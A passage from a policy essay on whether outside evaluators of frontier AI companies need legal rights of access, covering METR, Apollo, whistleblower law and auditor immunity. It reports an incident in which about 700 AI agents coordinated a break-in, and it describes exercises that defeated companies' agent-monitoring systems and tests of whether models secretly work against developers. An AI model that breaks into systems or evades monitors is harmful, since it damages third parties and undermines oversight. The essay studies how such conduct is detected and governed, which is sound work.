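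The Secretary would have less evidence about smaller companies. An emergency order could be issued against any frontier developer, but only the very large ones would have an IVO. If a company with $2 billion in AI spending had a dangerous model, the Secretary might have only a yearly audit of whether the company followed its own framework, plus any incidents it had reported. A developer below the "large" tier would not have the audit either. The Secretary could order such a company to stop using its model, but would have to gather the evidence without any right to examine it.

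## Evaluators who have access only by the company's consent

Regulators will often depend on evidence from evaluators invited by developers. A developer breaks no law by turning such an evaluator away. The evaluator can ask again, publicize the refusal, or test the products the company sells to the public. If a contract promised access, the evaluator could sue, but damages would not give it access to the model, which the company may have retired by the time of the judgment.

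An evaluator that gains access takes a risk if it reports what it finds. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Suppose an evaluator invited by Harrow, the invented company, proves the hospital flaw and sends the evidence to a regulator. Harrow could sue for breach of contract. It could also decline to invite the evaluator back, which is probably the greater deterrent because Harrow could do so without going to court or giving a reason.

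### METR's six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They accepted the terms described earlier, which limited them to seven agreed questions. They could not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

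OpenAI first offered two days of access and about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers noted in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back twice, and in mid-August it shared 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board where the attack was organized. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff in some depth. This extra access, which the original plan did not require, made the report far more reliable.

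The researchers also depended on OpenAI for computing power. The transcripts were too long to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free credits. OpenAI raised their speed limit tenfold between the first visit and the last. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

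Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations in the public version and removed some details of how the main model was trained. The researchers also changed the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on a draft. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted.

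State officials had no automatic right to the missing details. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in did not trigger California's duty to report incidents, because the state defines incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation.

### Anthropic's resident evaluators

Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture are off limits.

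Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* attributes the exception for architecture to Anthropic's fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR keeps the six evaluators apart from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

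Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents. METR (2026) had already assessed five redactions individually in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It found that one passage labeled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

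These terms apply only to METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

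### OpenAI's four agreements

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Limits on publication | Length |
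|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | No veto; redactions in fixed categories | Ongoing |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redaction of confidential information; possible delay | One training run; a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Redaction may cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Four months |
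| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 |

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual researchers and chooses which staff they may speak to. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal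 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to meet other staff.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data are unfavorable. Apollo will struggle to enforce that promise because it cannot judge the reason for withholding a document it has not seen. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

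*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers normally allow this time too, because publishing a flaw too early helps attackers. But they usually set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it expires whether or not the company has finished. Without such a deadline, a company could hold up a report for as long as the repair takes.

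Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has advertised a right for evaluators to take findings to a regulator. The published terms partly make up for this at Anthropic by letting METR publish reports, which officials can read, though without the redacted passages. No law requires either company to renew an agreement. OpenAI's pilots will expire within months, so it could drop an unwelcome evaluator without cancelling anything.

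### Public bodies without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also work by agreement. Both employ government staff, but neither can order a developer to hand over a model. When Anthropic left the British institute out of testing Mythos 5.1, the institute had no legal remedy.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes standards but does not regulate. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before and after release. In practice, CAISI is in a stronger position than its British counterpart because the Commerce Department also administers the export controls that it used against Anthropic in June 2026. A developer that depends on the department's goodwill will hesitate to turn away its testers. But that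 pressure is informal, and the department can use it for trade policy as easily as for safety.

Neither institute needs consent if a developer publishes a model's weights. In 2025 CAISI used its own systems to run and evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments, according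 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A company that missed the December deadline would face no statutory fine. The administration could respond through its purchasing decisions or export powers, but the accord gives it no new legal authority. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if the company had falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor. It brought similar cases for years against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. The commission would have a much weaker case against a company that hired an auditor and then showed it very little.

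The accord's closest precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not check, a problem that auditors are supposed to solve.

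### Whether consent is enough

There is a reasonable argument that evaluators don't need a legal right to access. Companies want evaluators the public believes, and the public believes only those with real access, so companies will grant it.

Events in 2026 give it some support. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, explained that METR had no formal access commitments from developers. Then, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also lists two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and each found new vulnerabilities.

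But a company most wants to be believed when it expects a good result, and one that already knows of a flaw would rather postpone the evaluation. A delay may make investors and customers suspect a serious problem if the company is about to sell shares to the public and outsiders know that it had planned an evaluation. They usually won't know of such plans for a model that the company uses only internally.

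The public also probably can't tell how much access an evaluator had. A hospital manager who reads that four respected organizations are working inside OpenAI may not learn that their access is narrow. Journalists correct this to some extent, and reports on the limits of OpenAI's agreements appeared within two days. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo also publish the limits of their work. Still, publicity helps only if the company changes its terms in response, and the record so far is mixed. Reuters reported that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Ten days later, Anthropic had dropped this demand for METR, although it kept a right of approval over newer evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports, but the access it granted in November fell well short of what Altman had promised.

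Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher, described watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access after that promise. When Balesni asked colleagues why the talks were necessary, nobody had a good answer. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes this account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The audits Illinois will require from 2028 will mainly check this.

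A company that grants generous access can still influence what evaluators write, because the evaluators want to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. In a footnote to the METR inquiry, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

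An honest evaluator could reason the same way. Suppose it expects to find six serious faults at Harrow over the next three years if it keeps its access. If blunt wording in this year's report raises the chance of losing that access by 20 percentage points, the evaluator would lose 1.2 of those findings on average. An evaluator that cared only about safety would soften the report unless blunt wording did more good than those findings would. If it had a legal right to return, blunt wording would not put its access at risk, and it would no longer have this reason to soften the report.

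To METR's credit, it disclosed this pressure and still published a damaging report, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR also took no payment from OpenAI beyond the free credits. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need any one company's fees. But it still depends on companies for access, because only a handful build frontier models and METR cannot study their internal systems without their cooperation. Brundage and colleagues suggest new ways of paying auditors, which would reduce auditors' financial dependence. Their proposal for standard terms of engagement would do more to secure access, especially if the terms included a minimum period and a ban on ending access because of a finding.

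### The case for requiring evaluators by law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require what his company now does by choice. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could also block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

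David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the established companies it claims to restrain. The charge has some merit, because a rule that Anthropic can easily follow could burden a smaller rival heavily. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by limiting the duty to the biggest companies, as the FRONTIER Act does for its licensed auditors. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to admit evaluators too, but unlike a voluntary scheme, the same rule would also cover any developer that never volunteers.

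A more serious worry is that companies would reduce access to the legal minimum. Illinois grants its auditors access only to "materials", far less than METR has at Anthropic, and a company under a weak mandate could end its voluntary arrangements and point to its compliance with the law. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by requiring staff interviews and model testing from the start. They could also let a deeper voluntary evaluation count toward the legal duty if the evaluator can report to the authority without the company's consent.

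### Who the whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's six staff do that kind of work at Anthropic's offices, but METR employs them, so the clause almost certainly does not protect them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have extended protection to contractors and unpaid advisers.

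Illinois gives outside evaluators no more protection. Its general Whistleblower Act bars employers from punishing their own workers, and the penalty section of the state's AI law lists five violations, none of which is retaliation against an auditor. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, subcontractors and their staff as well as employees, and counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of its own rules. It is much less clear how far the directive would help an American evaluator working in California.

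American trade-secret law gives evaluators partial protection. Under a 2016 federal statute, an individual, whether an employee or an outsider, is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The statute would not protect an evaluator who told the AI Office, which is a foreign authority. It also would not clearly cover a report of Harrow's hospital flaw, since selling a model with a weak safeguard may break no law. The evaluator would have to point to a violation, such as Harrow breaking a promise to follow a safety framework.

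Employees who talk to evaluators are also at risk. SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not reports to an evaluator working on site. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's inquiry, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now say less to Apollo or Transluce. A law that gives evaluators access to staff should therefore also protect the staff who answer their questions.

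None of these laws deals with the most likely form of retaliation, refusing to renew the evaluator's access. A company can always claim that it wanted a different specialist. Lawmakers could require a developer that ends an evaluation within, say, a year of a critical report to give the authority its reasons and an unredacted copy of the report.

### Immunity for licensed auditors

Unlike METR, an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would not depend on the developer's consent. The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. If an IVO approved Harrow's model and someone later used the model to attack a hospital, the victims could sue Harrow but would have almost no chance against the IVO.

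Without some protection from liability, few organizations could afford the work. The $71 million that METR raised in half a year would cover about 7% of a $1 billion judgment, and insurers may not cover losses on that scale. A small auditor at risk of bankruptcy might also refuse to approve anything, which would make its reports useless.

The drawback is that an auditor with little to lose may be careless. An IVO could still lose its license, but a firm about to close might not mind. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower safe harbors that protect only auditors who follow established best practice and that leave victims someone to sue. Congress could adopt this by making an IVO's immunity depend on whether it used recognized methods and disclosed every restriction on its access. An IVO that approved a model it had barely seen could then be sued.

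The immunity concerns catastrophic harm, so it would not obviously stop a developer from suing an IVO for leaking trade secrets. It also does not protect evaluators without a license, so METR would get no protection for the work it now does by invitation.

### Safe harbor for independent researchers

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer must use its model as ordinary customers. Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, but testing those safeguards requires such attempts. A company that objects can close the researcher's account, as Facebook did in 2021 to academics at New York University who were studying its political advertising. A company might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

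The legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has diminished. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate one of the act's main provisions by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers. But that policy does not bind companies, and testing whether a model lies to its users may not count as security research.

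Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Because a criminal could ask a model for a nerve-agent recipe and claim to be doing research, they suggest that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Such a safe harbor would protect researchers from punishment but would not give them access to anything that customers cannot see.

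Customers' access can be enough to expose a fault. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Within seven months all three companies had released new versions with lower error rates for darker-skinned women, according to a follow-up study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini. The companies had not invited the researchers, and no regulator had ordered a repair. However, the products were on sale and anyone could see whether an answer was right, two advantages that testers of frontier models often lack.

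Testing through a customer account would have revealed much less about the Hugging Face attack, because customers could not use either of the models involved in the form used in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype, never intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.
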